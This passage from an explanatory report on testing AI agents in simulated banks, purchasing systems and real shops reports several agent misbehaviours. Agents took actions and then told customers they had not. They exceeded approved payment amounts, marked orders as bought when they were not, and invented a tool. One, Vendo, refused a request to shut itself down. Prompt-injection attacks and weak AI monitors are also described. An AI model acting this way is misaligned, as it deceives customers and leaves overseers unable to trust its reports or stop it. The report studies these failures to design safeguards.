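The type of task also matters. On difficult web searches, the stronger GPT model recovered 95.8% of the gap when given the full log, although restarting would have been cheaper. A fraud investigation may resemble a search more than a programming task, because the recipient mainly needs the evidence collected so far. Ganz and colleagues switched models at fixed points, whereas a real agent would more often hand off when it was struggling.

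The experiment tested only models, so it doesn't show whether an agent's wrong turns would also mislead human analysts, or whether analysts would skip a long log altogether. Until someone tests this, a bank could show analysts the short message and the original records first and keep the agent's full log one click away.

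## Tests in simulated banks and purchasing departments

Most of the experiments so far test a single decision, such as whether to retry a booking or hand off an alert. In a simulated workplace, an agent makes many decisions within one task. It has to find the right rule, call tools on a copy of a company's database, deal with a customer or colleague, and stop at the right point.

### How a final-state grade works

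Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, released *τ-bench* in 2024, and many later tests follow its design. It contains 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A second language model plays the customer from a hidden script. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she wants the one that saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

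The agent can read the shop's policy and call tools that look up or change orders, but it cannot see the script. After the conversation, software compares the database with the only correct result, which here is a return of the water bottle and no other change. It also checks that the agent's messages contain both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. This grading is fast and needs no judge, but it works only if each task has a single correct result. The developers ran each shop task more than 40 times to find scripts that allowed more than one.

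In the first tests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a shop task (pass^8) was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, a 61% success rate would have given a pass^8 of 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have handled some requests correctly almost every time and failed often on others.

Scores have risen since. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found in *Beyond Task Completion* that GPT-5 completed 79% of the retail tasks and 60% of the airline tasks. In the public τ²-bench runs that Advani searched for false successes, eight models had a combined success rate of 78% in airline and retail runs and 89% in telecom runs.

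Researchers at Sierra have also built harder tests. In a September 2026 successor to *τ-bench*, a coding agent has to build a customer-service agent, which is then graded. The coding agent gets a firm's records, a client to question and a limit on running costs. The coding agents tested asked the client almost no questions and usually delivered the first design that ran.

### Correct results from the wrong behaviour

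An agent that does nothing would have beaten GPT-4o on the airline tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. It passes the tasks in which the agent should change nothing, for example because the customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. It also looks perfectly reliable on the airline tasks, since its pass^k is 38% for every k.

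A purchasing test would have the same flaw if the right answer were to reject the $18,000 scanner request. An agent that rejects the request and an agent that crashes both leave the database without an order. The test can distinguish them only if it also requires a recorded refusal with the correct reason.

Cao and colleagues found a related fault in the simulated customer. It sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not act. In some of these runs, the database was already correct, so the agent passed by accident.

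An agent can also reach the correct result by breaking the rules. The creators of *τ-bench* acknowledged this in 2024, giving the example of an agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. To measure how often it happens, Cao and colleagues ran three models four times on each task and had GPT-5 read every conversation. A success counted as clean only if the agent passed six checks:

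- its actions followed the policy
- it described the policy correctly
- it had done what it claimed to have done
- it reported prices, dates and other data accurately
- it respected the customer's stated wishes
- it answered the customer's questions

| Model and tasks | Correct result | Correct and clean | Correct in all four attempts | Correct and clean in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
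| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes included at least one violation. Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on the shop tasks under the ordinary grade, but lower once violations counted.

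These violations vary in seriousness. On the airline tasks, almost half of Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations were false statements about policy, while Mistral-Large-3 often invented flight details or miscalculated refunds. In purchasing, telling the supervisor that the scanners have a three-year warranty when the contract says one year would count the same as ordering them without approval, although a firm would want to weight these violations differently.

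Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed about 95% of them. They did not do the same for the successes that GPT-5 had passed as clean, so it may have missed violations. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) reports a similar pattern in CXBench, a benchmark for regulated customer service, where 80.1% of the runs with the right outcome followed a non-compliant process.

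### Two years of models, small gains in reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which first appeared in February 2026, tested whether newer models are more dependable as well as more accurate. It ran each of 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. It used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. It also used GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that require web browsing and file handling.

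One of their twelve measures, outcome consistency, is (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because they designed the measure to separate consistency from accuracy.

Overall reliability rose only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request without changing its meaning. Two supervisors who ask for the same scanners in different words could therefore get different results. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models find more ways to attempt a task.

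The newest models broke fewer rules and estimated their own accuracy better, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The researchers used a language model to judge violations and ran each benchmark with one harness, so another harness could give different results.

### A bank with 698 policy documents

In *τ-bench*, the whole policy fits in the agent's instructions, but bank staff often have to find the right rule first. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates this search with an invented bank that has 698 documents on products, procedures and tools. The average task requires 18.6 of these documents and 9.5 tool calls. Many tools appear only in the documents, so an agent that doesn't find the right document cannot carry out the action.

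In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the card's policy and recent transactions mean the agent has to cancel it instead. The scripts can also change the facts midway. In one, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer then finds one in a jacket pocket.

GPT-5.2 had the best score across 97 tasks, at 25.5%, and no model completed more than 13.4% of tasks in all four attempts. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the documents each task needed, so they didn't need to search, the best score rose only to 39.7%, by Claude Opus 4.5. The agents still had to combine rules from several documents and apply them to a customer's changing account.

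In *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, had about the same success rate, 24.8%, with an ordinary keyword search. The researchers then added a memory system that stored a written rule after each attempt. When an attempt failed, the system also received the correct sequence of actions. The success rate rose to 39.7% across four attempts per task.

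The agent was repeating the same 97 tasks, though, so it could reuse corrections from the same task. A firm's requests are rarely identical, and the gain on similar ones could be much smaller. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system.

### Correct totals, wrong recipients

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested more recent models on 50 tasks in two simulated banks. In half of the tasks, the agent received one assignment, and in the rest it worked with Marcus Tan, a simulated manager who supplied information, approved payments and changed instructions. Each model attempted each task eight times. Software and a language model checked the attempts, and an attempt passed only if it met every scored requirement.

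| Model | One assignment: passed | Passed all eight attempts | With Marcus: passed | Passed all eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 32% | 42.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 24% | 44.0% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0% | 36.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 4% | 36.5% | 0% |

Most differences between models were within the margin of error. Grok 4.7 passed 22 of the 25 tasks with Marcus at least once in eight attempts, but it passed none of them every time.

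Some wrong results would pass a simple check of totals. In one task, the agent had to divide $40,000 in cash among three partners with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%. They also owned $19,000 in securities and an unpaid $275 debt assigned to the first partner. Gemini left the debt out in all eight attempts, and Grok in seven. This gave the first partner $165 too much and the others $96.25 and $68.75 too little, but the payments still added up to $40,000.

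In another task, agents charged a customer twice for the same processing fees in 27 of 32 attempts. They credited amounts that already had the fees deducted, then charged the fees again. Each action looks reasonable alone, so the completion condition has to check the customer's final balance.

Agents also acted without proper approval. In nine audited tasks, they carried out the payment or other action in 255 attempts, 41 of which did not match an approval. Thirty-one had no approval yet, five exceeded the approved amount and five fell $20.47 short of it. Grok had none of these failures. In one attempt, Gemini read that its revised request was still pending but transferred $51,800 anyway, when only $43,650 had been approved. The harness could have blocked this transfer by comparing the amount with the approval record.

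Agents also left work unfinished after deciding correctly. In the tasks with one assignment, they reached an acceptable decision in 574 attempts but did not complete the required actions in 173 of them, or 30%. For example, if an agent correctly holds a suspicious payment but never asks anyone to verify the recipient, the case stays open.

A second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, agreed with the original judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, on about 98% of pass or fail decisions. Both were also among the models tested. Rupawalla keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train models on them, which also prevents others from rerunning the tests without his permission.

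### Changing only the harness

A bank that chooses a model by its benchmark score will usually run it in a different harness from the one used in the benchmark. To test how much the harness matters, Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, ran four open models in five harnesses on the same 156 customer cases, 3,120 conversations in all. The bank's manual paraphrased EU rules on subjects such as credit, payments and data protection. Software scored the actions and messages, counting both forbidden actions and wrongful refusals as errors.

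The table shows the share of cases handled correctly by all four models together and by the two whose results varied most.

| Harness | All four | Qwen3.8-flash-next | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software does every lookup first, then the model returns one list of actions | 90.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| The model calls tools one at a time, with the manual in its instructions | 88.8% | 89.7% | 84.6% |
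| The same loop, but the model has to search for the manual's rules | 87.3% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| The same loop, plus eight years of harmless customer history | 88.5% | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| The same loop, plus a second copy of the model that reviews each action and message | 92.1% | 93.6% | 92.9% |

Qwen ranked first of the four models with the reviewer and last when it had to search for the rules. A third model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, hardly changed. The overall test of whether harnesses affect models differently missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), so the changes in rank don't establish a reliable ordering of models, but they are a reason to test models in the intended harness.

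The reviewer reduced forbidden actions from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without adding wrongful refusals, though runs with it used about 1.8 times as many input tokens. It did not help with the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan. Agents handled those cases correctly 66.7% of the time with or without it, probably because both copies of the model miscounted the days. Ordinary software can count days exactly, so the harness should count them.

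In 26% of the 287 conversations with a violation, the agent took an action and then told the customer it had not. Typically, it processed a late loan withdrawal and then explained that the deadline had passed. A supervisor who read only the conversation would see a correct refusal. Two language models identified these cases, and Huyut largely agreed with them after checking a sample blind.

The denials may be more common in this test than in real conversations. The customer's second message was fixed in advance and asked for an exception even when the agent had already granted the request, which could have led the agent to refuse. Huyut also used moderately sized models that a bank could run on its own computers, with extended reasoning turned off. Stronger models might count days better.

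### FraudBench

The customers in these banking tests are honest. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) replaces them with simulated fraudsters. It reuses the 698 documents from *τ-Knowledge* and adds 125 fictional customers with accounts, cards and payment histories. The agent has 17 tools for verifying identities, changing contact details, freezing cards, transferring money and handing a case to a person.

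The public set contains 107 handwritten tasks: nine for each of ten classes of fraud, plus 17 longer attacks with several connected steps. A small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, plays the caller. Pai and Xian avoided models with stronger safety training, such as Claude Fable 5, because those models often refused to play a fraudster, which would have made the bank's agent look safer than it was.

An otherwise safe request may be unsafe if the caller failed an identity check or made a revealing remark earlier in the conversation. For example, a customer may normally move money between their own accounts, but not after saying that the money belongs to someone else. An agent that checks only the latest request would approve the transfer. The harness can reduce this risk by saving each failed check and warning sign in the task's state, so that the agent still has them after the conversation is summarized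 or the subject changes.

The agent should often end a task by refusing the request, handing off the case or leaving an existing block in place. To pass a typical task, it must also recognize the sign of fraud, reveal no protected information and record important actions. If it hands off the case, it must give the correct reason, because a wrong one could mislead the analyst. For example, an agent would fail if it detected a probable account takeover but reported a forgotten password.

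| Defending model | Tasks handled safely, of 107 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69 | 64.5% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 62 | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57 | 53.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53 | 49.5% |

Each model attempted each task once. A score of 64.5% on 107 tasks has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the ranking of models with similar scores is uncertain.

The next table adds up the results of all four models.

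| Class of fraud | What it involves | Handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | Misuse of a payment card or its controls | 30 of 36 |
| Data exfiltration | Obtaining information the caller may not have | 28 of 36 |
| Prompt injection | Text that poses as an instruction to the agent | 27 of 36 |
| Social engineering | Pressure or false authority | 27 of 36 |
| Synthetic identity | An invented or blended identity | 25 of 36 |
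| Account takeover | Gaining control of someone else's account | 24 of 36 |
| Phishing | Misuse of stolen personal details | 20 of 36 |
| First-party fraud | A customer's own false claim | 16 of 36 |
| Authorised payment scam | A genuine customer deceived into paying | 14 of 36 |
| Money mule | Moving criminal money through an account | 5 of 36 |
| Attacks with several connected steps | An earlier event makes a later request unsafe | 25 of 68 |

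In the three classes with the lowest scores, the caller is usually the account holder, so an identity check does not reveal the fraud. A bank could require a person to approve payments that show signs of these frauds, even when the agent has verified the customer. But each class has only nine tasks, so the scores are rough.

Those scores come from runs in which the search tool returned the relevant policy documents. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the policy itself, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.1% when it had to search. Pai and Xian attribute Flash's drop to searching, but the cause is uncertain because they assigned specific documents to only 21 of the 107 tasks and ran each setting once.

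GPT-5.4 Nano also graded the conversations. Pai and Xian designed a software check for forbidden tool calls, account changes and leaks, but did not use it for these results. They warn that the grading model may pass an agent that reveals protected information and then refuses the request. The scores could therefore be too high.

FraudBench also has no honest customers who make similar requests, so a higher score could mean that an agent is better at spotting fraud or just more likely to treat any customer as a fraudster. To choose an agent using the earlier costs of $300 for releasing a fraudulent payment and $60 for blocking a good customer, a bank needs both error rates.

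### Approval decisions in a simulated company

In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a company with 11 agents in six departments, each with its own tools and records. Three of the agents, specialists in finance, legal and procurement, decide whether to approve a request, reject it, or require documents or prior approval. They must also cite the correct rule and point out missing information. The rules come mostly from the public handbook of the software company GitLab, and 94 of the 290 concern procurement.

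DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best on 80 requests with a single stage, getting 80% right. GPT-5-mini did best on 20 requests with several stages, where it scored 40%. These figures combine all three specialists, so they do not measure how well agents handle procurement alone.

A request with several stages fails if any stage fails. An agent that passes each stage 80% of the time would pass three independent stages 51% of the time, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 30% of these requests. Later specialists received a summary of the earlier decisions and were supposed to judge their own part independently, which may have made the requests harder. There were 20 requests, so chance could also explain part of the gap.

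In the company's other departments, agents that needed to update a record sometimes searched for it in the wrong field, found nothing and created a new one. A purchasing agent that looks for order 5071 by its request number could make the same mistake and buy another 40 scanners. The harness should allow a new order only after a search by every identifier that the purchasing system supports.

### Is an agreement a completed negotiation?

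A purchasing agent may also have to negotiate the price. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had agents bargain over a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the seller $30, and the buyer can resell it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether customers are likely to want about 40 units or about 80. The agents alternate offers for up to ten rounds, and neither earns anything if they don't agree.

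In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, nine models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible joint profit. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical optimum of 1.25. When Liang and Xu applied a cost to each delay, the agents kept only 66.2% of the possible profit.

That cost was a number in the agents' instructions. A round between two programs takes seconds, so the real loss from extra rounds may be small unless a person has to approve every offer. Fewer rounds also did not always mean more profit. The strongest models took 3.25 rounds and captured 98.9% of the possible profit, while the weakest took 2.75 and captured 91.0%.

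Agreement alone is a poor test of whether a negotiating agent has finished its task. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to reject such offers. The rate was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the strongest. For example, a seller that agrees to supply 60 units for $1,700 loses $100 if the units cost $1,800 to make. Software can detect this loss by subtracting the cost from the price before the agent accepts.

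Every pair of agents in the experiment could make a profitable deal, so walking away was never the best result. For a real buyer, even a profitable contract may not be the right one, because another vendor may have quoted a lower price. The completion condition for the scanners should therefore also rule out a price above the best other quote. If no offer meets that condition, ending without an agreement is a proper result.

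The agreement rate also doesn't measure how the buyer and seller split the profit. When two copies of a model negotiated with each other, the buyer received on average 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The delay costs in the instructions affected the split even more than the choice of model did. A high agreement rate could mean that the agent concedes too much, so a firm should compare its agent's prices with those of past purchases. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval rules and cost databases that companies add to such systems, so their loss rates are for models without those controls.

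### Reading without acting, and acting without reading

Instructions at work are often less precise than "order 40 scanners". *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) tested what agents do with vague instructions. Ten models were given folders of simulated public-service records, such as hospital staffing plans and city budgets. The records contained overdue reviews and gaps in the data, and no user was available to answer questions.

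With open instructions such as "Do what you want", agents read the records in 96.9% of runs, but wrote a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When asked to write a short summary of the files, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only 50.0%. Some may have thought they were being asked for a list of the files, which they could write from the file names alone. Even so, a completion condition that only checks whether a summary exists would pass agents that had not opened the records.

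A more natural request, to look at the files and see what needed doing, did not help much. Most of the models still read the files and then did nothing. Many noted that they needed an instruction, which is sensible when nobody has assigned any work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, worked on one of the open problems in 87% of runs, but in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records.

The models were mostly small or old, and the tests did not involve purchasing. The same failure could plausibly occur when a supervisor asks an agent to "see where we are with the scanners". The agent might read the stock list and stop, or send a confident update without checking the order. The firm can reduce both risks by specifying which records the agent must read and what result it must produce. If the agent cannot tell which result the supervisor wants, it should ask.

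### How far the simulations carry over to real work

Simulated people can be too accommodating. In one Bank-World task, a customer sells a truck and wants to keep part of the money for payroll but doesn't say how much. One agent asked and learned that the amount was $6,000. Another moved all the remaining $10,105.91 into the customer's operating account without asking. The simulated manager was supposed to reveal the $6,000 only if asked, but told the agent to leave the money where it was. A real customer might have complained, and the bank would then have had to reverse the transfer.

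Real people can also be harder to deal with than scripted ones because they change their minds unexpectedly. A supervisor may not know which scanner works with the warehouse software, while the customer in *τ-bench* follows a script that allows only one result. Real fraudsters can learn from one call and adapt in the next, whereas FraudBench's callers follow fixed scenarios.

Agents may also behave differently because they suspect a test. In early versions of Bank-World, one agent called an email "likely planted". Another split a $204 credit into two deposits because it assumed that the grader expected two, though the customer lost nothing. Rupawalla removed some of the clues and leaves open whether the same failures would appear in real banking work.

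The simulated policies are more complete than many real ones because each task needs a correct answer, so its designers have to settle conflicts between rules in advance. Cao and colleagues point out that their method cannot detect breaches of unwritten professional norms. Huyut's manual is stricter than EU law in several places, so some of the violations he counted would have been legal.

A 55% score in Bank-World does not mean that an agent would fail 45% of a bank's cases, because the designers chose difficult tasks and a real bank also has many simple ones. The effect of a single change, such as adding a reviewer or supplying the right documents, is more likely to carry over to real work, although Huyut's results show that even this can depend on the model.

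A purchasing department can build a more relevant test from its own closed requests. For each request, it would restore a copy of the purchasing database to the day the request arrived, let the agent work on the copy, and compare the agent's orders, approvals and refusals with outcomes staff have confirmed as correct. If the agent handled 300 randomly chosen requests without an error, the department could be 95% sure that its error rate on similar requests was below 1%. Requests that should be refused may be rare among ordinary purchases, so the department would need a separate sample of rightly refused requests to estimate how often the agent would approve them.

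## Live purchasing and logistics operations

An agent in a live operation spends real money and deals with customers and suppliers who do things nobody planned for. Unlike in a simulated test, nobody has written the correct answer in advance. The best-documented case is Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's partner, the safety-testing company Andon Labs, has since opened a store and a café that agents manage.

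### Project Vend, phase one

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. In spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius. The agent had to choose the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. Anthropic gave it these tools:

- web search, to find products and suppliers
- email, to contact wholesalers and request physical work
- notes, to keep balances and cash forecasts that would not fit in the model's context
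- the chat service Slack, to talk with customers
- control of the prices at the checkout

The email tool could not send real emails. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without the agent's knowledge, and its staff restocked the shop. The supplier side was therefore partly simulated, but the customers and goods were real.

Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused requests for harmful goods, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. Customers also talked it into discounts and free items. It gave Anthropic employees 25% off, and when a customer pointed out that they were almost all of its customers, it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within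 days.

For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. A harness can prevent this mistake by inserting the account details from a fixed record, so that the model never has to write them.

The agent's notes were not reliable either. On 31 March it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next day it claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. Anthropic could not fully explain the episode. Notes that a model writes for itself can contain invented events, so a harness should store them separately from the orders and payments that software has recorded.

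### Phase two and the supervising agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes the second phase. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the business added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. The table lists the main changes.

| Change | Purpose | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Track customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries | No separate figure |
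| Inventory view with purchase costs | Prevent sales at a loss | No separate figure |
| Payment links | Collect money before ordering | No separate figure |
| Required checks before each quote | Look up the price and delivery time first | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones |
| Supervising agent | Set targets and approve financial exceptions | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many giveaways, but three times as many refunds and twice as much store credit |
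| Separate agent for merchandise | Design and order items such as T-shirts | Many products made a profit |

Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes, but the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from them rather than from the newer models and better prompts. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

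The supervising agent, Seymour Cash, was a weak approval gate. It approved roughly 89% of requests for lenient treatment of customers and denied more than 100. It ran on the same model as Claudius and, according to Anthropic, shared many of its blind spots. Refunds and store credit also offset the revenue saved by giving fewer discounts. Anthropic suggests that the business may have started making money despite this supervisor.

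The agent also made an arithmetic error. One progress message reported revenue of $2,649.20 toward a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, when it was $12,350.80. Ordinary software would calculate the gap correctly, and it could also reject any combination of price, discount and credit that falls below cost.

People kept control of payments throughout. Claudius had no payment tool, so it had to check with a person before it bought anything. People also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and got the agents out of bad deals.

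In one such deal, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. On another occasion, an employee reported a theft, and Claudius began negotiating to hire that employee as a security officer. It had no authority to hire anyone, and its offer of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage.

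Withholding the payment tool does not prevent these failures, because an agent can still offer a job or agree to a contract by sending a message. A firm should therefore treat messages to outsiders as write calls and require approval for any that make or accept an offer.

### The store and the café

In 2026, Andon Labs gave agents larger businesses to run. An agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, runs Andon Market, a San Francisco store that opened in April. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to make a profit (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). Luna has much more freedom than Claudius had. It chooses the goods and prices (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026), deals with vendors and hires staff. The staff greet customers and restock the shelves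 (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the name of its AI agent, Luna, describes when the agent consults people. According to the post, Luna makes most daily decisions alone, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and consults a "Board" when a tool breaks, when it lacks a capability or when it is unsure about strategy. An agent's account of its own independence is weak evidence, and the rule works only if the agent notices that something is wrong.

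That gap showed when one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so it issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for the policy and judge whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A scheduled check of arrival times against the policy would have flagged the lateness much sooner. As of August 2026, the store had made sales but no profit.

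The Stockholm café, which opened in mid-April 2026, had a similar problem with state. Its agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini and started with about $21,000. Citing the Associated Press, Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that by 12 May Mona had spent more than $16,000 and taken $5,700 in sales. That period includes setup costs, so the figures are weak evidence of whether the café could make money later.

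The agent Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of employees. Some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that the agent forgot past orders once they had left its context. If so, the harness could have prevented repeat orders by looking up recent orders and current stock before each purchase.

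Better records of past orders would not have prevented every mistake, because the agent, Mona, also needed to know what equipment the café had and what it could do. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. When staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded.

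Both businesses also had successes. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. These tasks have a clear end, unlike keeping the right amount of bread in stock.

### Why these agents failed

Many of the failures stem from the four decisions a company makes before an agent starts, about its tools, state, completion conditions and handoff rules. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes several more cases from seven vending machines, which had more than 500 users, ran on six models and sold over $14,000 of goods. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, although staff intervened regularly.

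In the worst pricing failure, an agent whose tool had no limits sold everything for $1 during a "Happy Hour", including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold $50 of store credit for $1, and one customer agreed to buy $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. It later estimated that the goods sold would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40. When somebody asked whether the sale was viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders. This handoff limited the damage, but it happened only because somebody asked. A minimum price in the harness would have blocked the first $1 quote.

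Lost state explains Luna's forgotten policy and probably Mona's repeated orders. It also led some vending agents to give customers false information about special orders. The correct details had left the model's context, or the agent had not looked them up.

The clearest failure of a completion condition came from Vendo, an agent that Andon Labs ran for about 25 Fortune journalists before a conference in June 2026. Its task was to buy items for attendees. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed the agent. It lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they had not been. It then ordered everything the night before, and the goods barely arrived in time.

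This is a false success in a live purchasing task, and it is well documented because the journalists were themselves the customers. If the harness had required a supplier's order number before marking an item "procured", the missing items would have remained open. It could also have handled each request as a separate task with its own saved state, so that the model did not have to track dozens at once.

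Some handoffs failed because nobody answered. At one location, people processed refunds by hand. When Andon Labs staff did not respond for some time, the supervising agent called the delay an "apocalypse" and created many useless notes and tasks. The harness should have marked the refunds as waiting, set a reminder and stopped running the model until the reminder was due. An approval gate worked in another case. An agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing algorithms for a customer who pretended to have $1 million, and the person who reviewed the email never sent it.

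Vendo also refused when a Fortune staff member asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. The refusal may have been correct, since a customer should not be able to shut down a supplier's purchasing agent. But a firm cannot rely on the agent to judge who may stop it, so the people responsible for the agent need a stop control in the harness that works whatever the model replies.

Other failures are harder to assign to one of the four decisions. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to fill Amazon shopping carts with a tool that did not exist. When an Andon Labs employee questioned this, it supplied a name and inputs for the invented tool. Most of the agents' bad discounts came from persuasion, and both companies suspect that training models to be helpful makes them too eager to please customers. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal also quickly manipulated a machine in their newsroom,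 according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Harness limits can cap the resulting losses, but they cannot remove the models' eagerness to please.

Andon Labs uses other language models to monitor its agents in real time. To save money, it gives these monitors short, overlapping stretches of messages, so they often cannot tell whether an agent's statement is true.

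### Flowr and draft orders for a supermarket chain

Supermarkets place far more orders than a vending machine does, but their orders are more regular. In *Flowr*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) describe a proof of concept they built with a large supermarket chain. Six agents forecast demand, watch stock, draft orders, contact suppliers, plan deliveries to shops and report exceptions. A supply chain manager supervises them through a chat interface.

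The agents may read sales and stock records, calculate quantities and draft orders without asking. The ordering agent ranks suppliers by reliability, price and delivery time, and marks an item for human review in any of these cases:

- The demand forecast has a confidence score below 0.70.
- No supplier has a reliability score above 0.80.
- Demand is more than 40% above its four-week average.

In a sample plan worth $30,203, the agent marked two items for the manager to review. It marked avocados because a promotion had pushed demand 52% above average, and rice because the usual supplier's reliability score was only 0.71 and the alternative cost 10.9% more. In both cases the manager has a specific question to answer, which is more useful than a general warning that the agent is unsure.

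After the agent drafts an order, it still needs the manager's approval and the supplier's confirmation of the goods and delivery time. The planning agent then allocates the stock to shops. Late deliveries, shortages and other exceptions go back to the manager with a suggested response.

However, the sequence of these steps is ambiguous. Bandara and colleagues state that no supplier order is confirmed without human approval, but they also describe the ordering agent passing each order to the supplier agent and the manager at the same time. If the supplier agent transmits the order immediately, the supplier receives it before the manager has approved it.

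Supply chain managers rated the draft orders 4.7 out of 5 for correctness, completeness and usability. They did not rate orders written by staff for comparison. Drafting used to take several hours per planning cycle, but the reported time saving does not subtract the time managers spend reviewing the drafts. The evaluation covered only two of the six agents, so it does not measure how often the whole process ended with the right goods on the shelf.

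The other agent tested, which plans deliveries, reportedly cut the distance trucks drove by 16% compared with manual planning. The agent's sample output gives 185 km for its own plan and 221 km for the manual plan, but the inputs listed in its instructions do not include a manual plan. The chain would need to compare the routes its trucks actually drove before relying on the 16%.

### Microsoft's tool for planners

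A firm can also use a language model in its supply chain without letting it order anything. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes a live system at Microsoft, which must decide where to send servers for its data centres. Conventional optimization software makes the plan. Planners then ask a language model questions, such as how much it would cost to install some servers a week earlier. The language model translates the question into a change to the software's mathematical model, the software calculates a second plan for comparison, and the language model explains the result.

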